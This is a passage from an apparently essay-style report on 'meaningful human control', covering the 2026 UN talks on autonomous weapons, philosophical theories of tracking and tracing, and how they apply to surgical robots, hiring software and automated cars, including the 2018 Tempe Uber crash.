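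The draft sets no figures for these limits. It also uses "should" rather than "must", which leaves open how far a state may ignore them. In the last session, Canada's delegate denied that the measures were existing or cumulative obligations. The Red Cross insisted that all of them are necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. It argued that the measures are already so general, with no maximum area or time, that weakening them further would make them meaningless.

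Limits on a weapon's behaviour don't help much when the people who use it send it to the wrong place. The drone that killed three civilians in the Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 would probably have met the draft's limits on target type, duration, area and number of engagements, because it was apparently looking for one type of target, had been sent to one place close to the front and could strike only once. It had no radio link, but the draft would accept a self-destruct mechanism instead. The strike would violate older law if the petrol station was not a military target or if the operators failed to take feasible precautions for the people sheltering there.

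### From the draft to the report of 4 September 2026

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 3 September, the chair circulated a revised text without the paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons, leaving the matter for future negotiations. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" could weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for going forward.

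More changes followed the next day. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September, but the report is officially dated 4 September because the chair stopped the clock so that delegates could finish. The piece describes the result as "significantly watered down" and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions.

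The table compares the December draft with what the chair, the delegations and Human Rights Watch reported about the final text. The UN's disarmament office lists the report itself as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

| December 2025 draft | By the final report |
|---|---|
| Covers systems that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator | Kept, with a new passage about a "specific group of targets" |
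| Prohibits the use of weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | Kept |
| Tells states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer such weapons | Deleted from the revised draft of 3 September |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Control must ensure compliance with international law, in particular the law of war | "International law applicable in armed conflict", according to the chair |
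| Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Rules also apply to design and development | References removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
| The system may not significantly change its own mission parameters | Absent, according to France |
| States must review significant modifications of a weapon | Absent, according to France |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Measures of control remain, but the number of engagements had dropped out during the last session |

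The clause on mission parameters seems to have been dropped very late. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye's delegate was still explaining how his government understood it, and a week later France listed it among the missing elements.

During the last session, the Red Cross asked the group to restore the limit on the number of engagements. It also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, whose status is unlikely to change before the weapon arrives. When presenting the final report, the chair mentioned measures for exercising control but did not list the individual limits.

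Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text lost references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft did not contain these words, so they must have entered a later version. Their loss is significant because predictable, reliable and transparent technology is the first of Roff and Moyes's four elements. The chair's account includes a requirement that people can understand how such a weapon is used and what effects to expect, which preserves part of the idea, but a weapon could meet this requirement and still be unreliable.

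Human Rights Watch says the text now covers only international humanitarian law, which seems slightly too pessimistic. The chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is arguably wider, since human rights law can also apply during a war. The British and American delegates favoured similar wording, while Israel wanted to refer only to humanitarian law.

The new passage in the definition may prove important. Hours before adoption, the chair put his interpretation of it on the United Nations record. In his reading, a particular formation picked out by the people planning an attack is a specific group of targets. If they have only named a class, such as tanks, and the system decides which ones to attack, the system still counts as an autonomous weapon. This implies that a weapon confined to the chosen formation is not an autonomous weapon.

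Amoroso and Tamburrini made almost the same distinction for missiles that need no guidance after launch. The distinction is sensible, but it will be hard to apply if the formation scatters. A commander might claim that all of one brigade's launchers are a specific group, even when they are hidden all over a province.

The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A ship's gun with an automatic mode would therefore seem to count even if its crew usually fires it by hand. This also prevents a manufacturer from escaping the definition by describing a weapon as mainly something else.

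Governments disagreed about the value of the outcome. Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that it was well below expectations, that important paragraphs had been deleted, and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The American delegate praised the agreed definition, which the group had long been unable to settle. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. It also said the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

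Türkiye is right that the report's elements are not binding, and the group only recommended that the Review Conference endorse them "without prejudice" to future discussions. But the report gives states an agreed description of the weapons and an agreed statement that compliance with the law requires control and human judgement, which together are more complete than anything the group had before.

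### The November conference

The Convention's parties hold a review conference only every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reports. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, formally proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

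Support for a treaty had been growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the Convention that were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. By early September, Human Rights Watch put the figure at 70 of the 128 parties. After the conference, Stop Killer Robots said more than 95 countries had expressed support there. But the Convention works by consensus, so a majority isn't enough.

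The talks ran through the night and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. The group is to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, and a binding protocol remains an option, as Anews explains.

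The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the parties settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* relays this from the Swiss broadcaster RTS, which also reported that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. According to the Guardian, as relayed by LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), the Russian delegation actively obstructed stricter limits by dragging out the talks, while the American delegation was merely unwilling to support binding rules. Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were prepared to accept one.

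In September the American delegate had asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. Austria had already said that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing, and Panama suggested cutting the meetings to five days a year if states only meant to repeat themselves. The outcome is closer to what the United States wanted. The group has a definite product to deliver, but its mandate concentrates on applying existing law, and states have postponed deciding whether the product will be legally binding.

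Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. She was also disappointed that procedural disputes had prevented the parties from reviewing how states carry out the Convention's existing rules.

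The Red Cross regretted what it called a missed opportunity, Anews reported. It still wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and complained that delegates had shut observers and campaigners out of many of the discussions.

Nakamitsu's description is fair in that the previous mandate covered only "elements" and the new one covers an instrument. But the expert group also decides by consensus, so either Russia or the United States can stop it from recommending a binding protocol in 2028 if it still opposes one.

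### Going around the consensus rule

The obvious alternative is the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. Stop Killer Robots had named it as a possible forum before the conference. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The Red Cross reads the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. A year earlier, the full Assembly had adopted a resolution on the same weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

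These votes show very broad concern, but they don't show that 163 states would sign a treaty, because voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than accepting limits on its own army. Several states also want the talks to stay where they are. South Africa supports a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the subject to another forum, and South Korea said that any effective rules need the major military powers.

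In 1997, states that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated one outside the Convention, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could well be negotiated outside the Convention too, and Russia would probably not join. The treaty would give its members a common standard for duration, area and human supervision. It would not legally bind other states, though Walsh's argument about stigma suggests that it might put some pressure on them.

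## Carrying the requirement over to other autonomous systems

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover a self-driving car, a surgical robot or a program that calculates people's taxes, but much of the worry behind meaningful human control also applies to them. It hardly matters to someone injured by a machine whether it was a drone or a delivery van if nobody understood what it might do or can fairly answer for it.

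Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, turned this worry into a general theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They think human control matters wherever basic rights such as life, physical integrity, freedom or privacy are at stake. They argue that transport accidents, healthcare and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. One of their examples is a driver who died in 2016 when his car, which was driving itself, mistook a white truck for part of the sky.

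This is a good reason to ask who controls such machines, but it doesn't yet show that a test written for weapons gives sensible results when applied to them.

### A piecemeal extension

Different people extended the requirement to cars, privacy and computer security, often without saying much about the other fields. Nobody seems to have proposed all three extensions together.

The comparison with cars dates back to at least November 2015, a few months after the open letter, when the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman published "Similar Ethical Dilemmas for Autonomous Weapon Systems and Autonomous Self-Driving Cars", an essay listed in the bibliography of CNAS's *The Ethical Autonomy Project*. Similar dilemmas don't amount to a common standard of control, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later sketched what such a standard would require of a car. They also named privacy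 and personal data as areas where it could apply, but didn't work out an example, and they did not mention computer security.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists existing work on automated cars, truck convoys, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2021) considers weapons and vehicles together. It discusses a general policy under which people would exercise "a certain significant level of judgment" over autonomous systems, and adds that the detailed rules differ across sectors and applications.

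The requirement was extended to computer security largely through writing about war. Devitt designed her advance directives partly for software that responds to cyberattacks. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, mentions defensive cyber tools as one reason control can't always require a person to watch.

So no founding document explains what the requirement means outside war. The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) observed that many principles for governing AI already called for "human control", and asked what this meant and how to assure it. The Delft theory is the most developed attempt at an answer.

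### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin with the philosophy of free will, where people have long argued about how much control someone needs over an action to be responsible for it. Incompatibilists think nobody can be responsible for an action that ordinary causes fully explain. Some conclude that humans have a special power to escape such causes, and others that nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for an action with ordinary causes, as long as the right kind of process produced it.

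The two philosophers build on compatibilism because it ties responsibility to the process that leads to an action, and a computer may be part of a process for which people remain responsible. If responsibility depended on a special human power instead, it might disappear whenever someone delegated a decision to a computer.

In their 1998 theory, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call the necessary kind of control "guidance control". It requires that the process behind a decision respond to reasons. Severe agoraphobia can prevent this. Someone with the phobia may see a person in the street who needs help, fully accept that helping is safe and right, and still be unable to go outside.

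It also requires that the process be the person's own. People make it their own by recognising, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still to blame if the result is bad. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but doesn't meet this requirement, because the reasons are someone else's.

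Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. They derive one condition for machines from each of these requirements.

### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition requires that a system's behaviour respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to explain why a true belief may fall short of knowledge. Suppose you leave the room during a Wimbledon final, come back to see Federer serve for the match, and switch off the television, certain that he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer later wins this year's final anyway. Your belief is true, but you would have believed the same thing if he had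 lost, so it does not track the result.

A machine can be right by luck in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that learned to tell wolves from huskies and seemed to do it very well. It was relying on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, and would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. A good test score is therefore weak evidence of tracking unless the testers also change the circumstances and check that the system changes its answer for the right reason.

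The condition doesn't demand perfection, and people have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose and whose reasons count. A car that won't exceed the speed limit may track the reasons of the legislature rather than those of a driver who wants to go faster. The theory doesn't settle such disputes. A system under meaningful human control can also serve bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have it under full control. By the same logic, the owner of an intrusive surveillance program may have full control of it.

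The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Philosophers often explain tracing with a drunk driver, who may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for the crash because of the earlier choice to drink. With complex machines, the outcome can be traced to someone other than the operator. A pilot who uses an automatic collision-avoidance system ought to check beforehand that it will let him do his duty, but he has to rely on the engineers and inspectors who worked on it. If they did their jobs badly, they may be responsible. Designers also have a duty to make the pilot's check reasonably easy.

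One person has to have both kinds of understanding. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the army's responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, there is a responsibility gap even though all the necessary knowledge exists. This is a strict requirement, because no single engineer understands every part of a modern car or aircraft. It seems reasonable to ask instead that one person understand what the whole machine can do and where it is likely to fail.

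### A person at the controls

On this theory, a person at the controls is not enough for meaningful human control, because that person may be able to influence only the less important parts of the process, lack information, or be unable to react in time.

Meaningful human control also doesn't require anyone to be present. Roorda, a military lawyer, argues that commanders keep control of an autonomous weapon if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch, even if no operator takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance but doubt that current procedures guarantee it. Ordering a general to assess a weapon before using it doesn't make the general able to do so. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what the general would have to consider, including the weapon's accuracy, the training of its operators, whether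 staff could switch it off immediately and whether an enemy could tamper with its software.

A surgical robot that closes wounds by itself could meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. Such a robot might slow down for fragile tissue and stop if the patient moved. If a blood vessel burst, it would seal the vessel even if that meant losing a small nerve, because experienced surgeons would do the same. Its behaviour would respond to good medical reasons in a wide range of situations, so it would meet the tracking condition.

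Suppose a surgical robot sacrifices a nerve and the patient loses feeling in two fingers. The surgeon who started the robot had half a day's training and didn't know it could make this choice. The engineers knew, but assumed that any surgeon using the robot would understand the choice and answer for it. The tracing condition fails because nobody understood both the robot and their own responsibility for what it did, even though the surgeon was present throughout.

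Better software wouldn't help here. The hospital would have to train the surgeon properly and settle in advance who answers for such choices.

Now suppose a well-trained surgeon accepts full responsibility for a simpler robot, which keeps stitching when a vessel bursts and takes too long to switch off. The outcome can be traced to her, but the robot doesn't respond to her reason for stopping. The manufacturer could add a sensor, or the hospital could use the robot only where serious bleeding is very unlikely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists could drive in a separate lane.

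### Four properties for designers

Neither condition specifies what an engineer should build, so Cavalcante Siebert and twelve colleagues at Delft, including van den Hoven, derived four properties that are more practical. They illustrated these properties with a car and hiring software.

The system needs an explicit **moral operating domain**. Car engineers already define an "operational design domain", the roads, weather and other conditions in which a car's automation should work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would add what the system ought to do in those conditions, since a tool can be capable of unacceptable uses, as a hammer can injure someone. Designers would have to ask the people affected which values matter and where they conflict, and should be prepared to conclude that nobody should use the system in some settings.

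People and machines need **compatible representations** of the task and of each other's abilities. If the driver expects the car to steer while the software leaves steering to the driver, nobody is steering. In hiring, the employer, the applicants and the software need to use the same definition of terms like "teamwork" or "creativity".

**Ability, authority and responsibility** have to match. A person should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A driver who has stopped paying attention may keep the legal authority to take over but lose the ability to do so. This property also answers the worry that a company could satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming someone to take the blame.

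The machine's actions must be **linked to human decisions**. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. An investigator should later be able to find the decisions that led to an outcome, so people have to record them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition.

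Their example of an imaginary employer shows the kind of problem the properties can help identify. Applicants record video interviews, and software scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The software's makers trained it on interviews with current employees and those employees' annual reviews. The employer sets a pass mark and receives a list of successful applicants, but neither the employer nor the applicants get an explanation of the scores.

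The employer has the authority to change the pass mark but little ability to judge what the score measures. The software's measure of creativity may simply reflect which people managers have liked in the past. A rejected applicant can't find out which human decision led to the rejection. Having a manager sign every letter wouldn't fix any of these problems.

The properties work better as a list of questions than as a pass or fail test. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that whether a system stays within its moral domain is not a yes-or-no matter. They also arrived at the properties by brainstorming across disciplines, rather than by comparing systems that people controlled well with systems that they didn't. Wood later brought these ideas, which were developed for cars and hiring, back into the military debate by citing the work as an example of the clear design requirements that meaningful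 human control can produce.

### Are weapons a special case?

Many people feel that weapons are different from other machines because they are built to kill. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* describes an "almost universal repugnance" at the idea of machines taking the decision to kill, and proposes to use it to drive a global movement. Few people feel the same repugnance at a computer making decisions about tax.

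*Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (Kakko, 2022) argues against separate standards for military AI, and uses a Finnish tax case to show that people expect human control in civilian life too. By "exceptional", Kakko means that the concept adds something to ordinary human control.

Finland's tax administration was making about 120,000 decisions a year with software alone. Some people had to pay their taxes twice, and others wrongly received threats of tax increases. After a case in 2018, the Deputy Ombudsman ruled that the procedure violated the Finnish constitution. The law required a named contact for each decision, but taxpayers got a general service number, and the official they reached knew nothing about how their case had been decided. The ruling also called for software that its users could understand and for a right to seek compensation.

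These demands came from Finnish law on good administration, but they look very much like the demands for accurate information and accountability in the weapons debate. Kakko reasons that if people refuse to let a computer settle their taxes alone, they should expect at least as much control over a weapon. That supports strict rules for weapons more directly than it supports applying the weapons test to other systems, but it shows that the same worry arises outside war.

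Kakko agrees that lethal and irrevocable outcomes call for more control. Nobody can reverse a death in the way a tax office can repay money. This is a reason to vary the level of control with the possible harm, as a hospital does when it supervises surgery more closely than catering. The moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill applies only to weapons, because a car that works properly kills nobody. Outside war, the case for human control has to rest on safety and accountability.

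### What people hear when they hear "control"

Smith (2016), a law professor who also works with engineers, raised a different problem with using the phrase outside weapons in *Controlling Humans and Machines*. People understand "control" differently. An engineer may think of sensors and motors in a feedback loop, a lawyer of authority that one party grants to another, and the public of runaway cars and killer robots. To control something can also mean to command it or merely to keep it in check.

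Defining the term doesn't get rid of these associations. The engineering body that defines levels of driving automation therefore avoided the term and listed what the driver and the system each do at every level. That is a good model for other fields, although vague legal terms can also be useful. In 1934 the US Congress deliberately left "control" undefined in securities law because it couldn't foresee all the ways people might exercise it.

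Outside the armed forces, "human" becomes ambiguous too. In the weapons debate it usually refers to the commander or operator. For hiring software it could be the designer, the manager, the applicant or the government that permits the product. Control could apply to the training data, the information the software may use, its scores, or whether anyone uses it. A company might truthfully claim that humans control its product while applicants have no influence. A regulator can check a claim of "meaningful human control" only if it specifies who controls what, when and by what means.

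Smith also worries that a principle favouring human control could block machines that restrain people. A smart lock can stop a stranger from firing a gun, and an electronic boundary could prevent an attack on a hospital. Smith cites the lack of alcohol locks and speed limiters in most cars as evidence that people put a driver's freedom ahead of everyone else's safety.

This need not follow from the requirement. As Smith notes, a human decision to attack can be necessary without being sufficient, so a person and a machine can each have a veto. The tracking condition allows for a machine's veto even more easily, since a car that won't start for a drunk driver responds to reasons that legislators, other road users and the sober driver share. But a mistaken veto can do harm. A gun lock that fails to recognise its owner could leave a soldier defenceless, so somebody has to understand and answer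 for the machine that holds the veto as well.

### Control without supervision

Wood thinks many supporters of meaningful human control ask for the wrong thing. He argues that if the requirement means live supervision of every strike, it is effectively a ban on autonomous weapons. He thinks limits that a person sets beforehand can be enough, even if nobody watches the system afterwards.

Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that can't tell tanks from bulldozers. A competent commander may rule out most mistakes in advance by sending it out at night, far from any building site. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood would say the commander controlled the weapon but not every outcome, as with a grenade whose fragments scatter unpredictably.

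He calls such systems "will-extending" because they carry out what a person has already decided. "Will-offloading" systems lead people to hand over the decision itself, and software that only gives advice can do this even if a human makes every final choice. The distinction is useful outside war. A hospital that uses software to reject applicants without a nursing licence has automated its own decision, but one that accepts an unexplained score for "compassion" has let the software decide.

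Wood also objects to the tracking condition. He imagines setting his office thermostat on a day when a colleague with a medical condition is due to visit, and the room gets too cold for the colleague. The thermostat can't respond to the moral reason for keeping the room warmer, but Wood thinks he still controls it and has merely been forgetful.

He is right about forgetfulness, but it weakens the tracking condition less than he thinks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to people and machines together, and an attentive owner with a simple thermostat can respond perfectly well. But if the owner can set the temperature only in the morning and the colleague arrives unannounced at noon, the owner and thermostat together can't respond. The owner's control then seems limited, even though nobody was careless. This limit hardly matters for a thermostat, but for a machine that could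 kill the visitor, it would be a good reason to require a way to intervene.

Wood's account also depends on conditions that civilian life often doesn't meet. He assumes competent users who act in good faith, and he rules out systems that learn while in use. Many car buyers have no special training in the car's automation, and the maker may change the software after the sale. Wood quotes a suggestion that ways of controlling AI that are acceptable in war may be at least as acceptable in fields that are no riskier. That conclusion is hasty, because armies have trained operators and a chain of command, which a family in a car lacks.

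### What carries over from the weapons test

The four elements that Roff and Moyes set out for weapons mostly apply to civilian systems too, except for the parts that come from the law of war.

| Part of the weapons test | Outside war |
|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Carries over |
| Accurate information | Carries over, though the relevant facts differ from field to field |
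| Timely human action | Carries over, and an appeal may be timely if the harm is reversible |
| Accountability | Carries over, often to a company or public body as well as a person |
| Distinction and proportionality | No direct counterpart |
| A human judgement for each attack | No counterpart |

The requirement in the row on timely action is less strict for civilian systems than for weapons. A person who corrects a wrong tax bill a month later can still change the outcome, provided the taxpayer has not lost a home in the meantime. A surgeon supervising a robot, however, has to intervene before it cuts.

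A commander may weigh civilian deaths against military gain, but a hospital can't justify a patient's death by pointing to the time its robot saves. The hospital can ask the patient to accept a risk, whereas an army doesn't ask the people who live near a target. Self-driving cars fall between these two cases, because the car's owner agreed to the risk but a cyclist beside it didn't.

Losing the concept of an "attack" causes the most trouble, because it determines when people must decide again. The law of war leaves the size of an attack open, but it requires someone to judge each one. No general law divides a car's journey or a hiring round into units that each need a human judgement.

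A requirement that a human be in charge of "the decision" can demand very different amounts of work, depending on the unit it applies to. If 10,000 people apply for jobs and the unit is the hiring round, one manager can meet the requirement by setting a pass mark in an afternoon. If the unit is the applicant and each review takes ten minutes, the same round needs about 1,667 hours of work.

A sensible substitute would be to require a new human judgement whenever the system reaches a situation that the last one didn't cover, and a separate judgement for each person where the harm is serious and hard to undo. The moral operating domain could mark the boundary, since the earlier judgement no longer applies outside it. This would work fairly well for hiring, where the software can wait for an answer. It would work less well for a car that leaves its domain at 100 km/h, because the car travels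 almost 28 metres every second while it waits for its driver.

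## Applying the requirement to automated cars

When a car reaches the limit of what its software can handle, whether anyone is in control depends first on who was supposed to be driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels by how the car and the human divide the work.

| Level | What the car does | Who is meant to be in control |
|---|---|---|
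| 0 | At most warns the driver or brakes in an emergency | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | The driver, who must watch the road all the time |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | The car, until it asks the driver to take over |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and can stop safely by itself | The car, with nobody inside on standby |
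| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | The car |

The most important boundary lies between levels 2 and 3, because a driver may be allowed to watch a film at level 3 but neglects a duty by doing so at level 2. Most automation on sale is level 2. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, describe its central difficulty as requiring drivers to stay as alert as ever with much less to do, when people with little to do lose concentration and react more slowly.

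The levels of driving automation assign tasks, but a person can be assigned a task they are unable to do. The levels also don't explain how anyone could control a level 4 car.

### Near and distant reasons

In 1985, the traffic psychologist John Michon divided driving into three kinds of task. Strategic tasks include choosing a destination, tactical tasks are manoeuvres such as overtaking, and operational tasks are steering and braking. On this model, a passenger who only chooses the destination still has some control.

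In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) argue that this demands too little. A person can set the destination without understanding anything that happens on the way. Software can also perform Michon's tasks, but only a human can be responsible for the result. They therefore return to the tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven and arrange the reasons that a system should respond to on a scale.

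When a car steers right, the driver may want to turn the wheel, leave the motorway, get home and be rested for work tomorrow, and all four intentions explain the movement. The intention to turn the wheel is closest to what the car does, and each of the others is more distant than the one before. Traffic law and social values are more distant still, and they belong to legislators and society as well as to the driver.

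Near reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the action than distant ones, but the scale only puts reasons in order. Someone on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle away from a crater has a near reason, even if the command takes 14 minutes to arrive. A driver whose command arrived that late could not prevent a crash, so the scale can't replace a time limit.

A train passenger wants to reach a certain town by a certain time but has no view about when the train should brake. A driverless car responds to the distant reasons of several people if it takes its passenger to the right place, obeys the law and protects others, even though none of them is steering. People can therefore control a car without a driver, provided the tracing condition also holds and somebody who understands the car is responsible for it.

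Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to the Tesla that drove into a lorry in 2016. The car responded very well to near reasons, since it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car couldn't act on that wish. It did not detect the lorry, and it had no way of detecting that a driver who had ignored repeated warnings was in no position to intervene, so it never slowed down and pulled into the emergency lane. Better automation would have given him more control, because the car would have done more of what he wanted.

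Under one simple proposed rule, a future car would follow the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. For example, Lucy is driving manually through fog, and her car swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen. John reaches the same wreck and wants to drive on. His car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells John to help.

Lucy would surely be grateful for what her car did. John's case is harder, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not advocating cars like his. They leave it to policymakers to decide which reasons a car should follow. Applying the rule also requires care in placing traffic law on the scale from near to distant reasons. A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a child has a near reason that conflicts with traffic law. The car should let her cross, but the rule allows this only if protecting life ranks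 as a more distant reason than obeying the law about the line.

What counts as a reason is also disputed. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system must track normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an action, and that tracking the wrong kind is morally problematic. John's wish to get home explains why he presses the accelerator but may not justify it. The correction is fair, but it makes the condition harder to test, because it is easier for engineers to ask drivers what they want than to establish what they ought to want.

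### Ten seconds and 361 metres

At level 3, the driver has to take back control when the car signals. UN Regulation 157 sets rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which operate at this level. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020). It originally limited the systems to 60 km/h, but an amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h from January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

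When the system reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin stopping, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure it may begin at once. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds if it doesn't slow down. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's usual upper limit for this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. An unresponsive driver could therefore travel more than half a kilometre between the request and the stop.

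The car keeps driving during those ten seconds, so the driver doesn't have to prevent a crash in the first second. The regulation also helps the driver notice the request. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts these rules, explains that screens the driver has been using for other activities must switch off automatically when the request comes.

Experiments give some idea of whether ten seconds is enough. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over after 2.7 seconds on average. Many of those studies put people in urgent situations, which make them hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to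 steer steadily again after regaining control.

| Interval | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover in Zhang and colleagues | 2.7 seconds | About 98 metres |
| Normal minimum wait under Regulation 157 | 10 seconds | About 361 metres |
| Slowest takeover in Eriksson and Stanton | 25.7 seconds | About 928 metres |
| Return to steady steering in Merat and colleagues | 35 to 40 seconds | About 1,260 to 1,440 metres |

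The distances were calculated from the times at a single speed, and not all the experiments took place at that speed. The experiments suggest that most people can get their hands on the wheel within ten seconds, but some can't, and many who do will not yet be driving well. A shorter average time isn't always better, because someone who grabs the wheel after two seconds may not have understood the traffic.

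So the takeover request alone doesn't provide timely control. The arrangement is acceptable because the car can stop without the driver. This safeguard is imperfect, since a car stopped in a motorway lane endangers everyone behind it.

### The Tempe crash

At level 2, and in test cars with a safety driver, there may be no takeover request. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene if necessary.

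The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in its report of November 2019.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| The next few seconds | It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier movements at each change |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised the danger but held back any braking for one second |
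| 0.2 seconds | It began to slow down and sounded an alarm |

The operator took hold of the wheel just before the impact and braked after it. The car was travelling at roughly 70 km/h and was about 110 metres away when it first detected Herzberg, which was more than enough distance to stop. Uber had programmed the one-second delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms, and it relied on the operator to handle anything the software couldn't. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside marked crossings.

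The car clearly fails the tracking condition. Herzberg's interest in surviving should have counted for far more than a smooth ride. The car did respond to a human reason, the wish to avoid unnecessary braking, but Uber had given it too much weight. Better object recognition would have helped, and so would a rule to slow down for anything the software couldn't classify.

The tracing condition gives a less simple result. The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the crash. Her job was to watch the road, and the board named her failure to do so as the probable cause. But it also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising operators poorly and doing too little about their fading attention. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

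The failure to watch can therefore be traced to the operator, but the software's design can't. The people who set the delay understood it and counted on her to compensate for it. From the driver's seat, she could hardly know how the software would respond to a person it couldn't classify. No one seems to have had both the necessary understanding of the whole arrangement and a proper sense of responsibility for it.

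Prosecutors closed the criminal investigation of Uber in March 2019 and later charged the operator with causing a death through negligence. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a legal study of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, treats the case as typical of a tendency to blame users rather than developers.

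### The Benavides verdict

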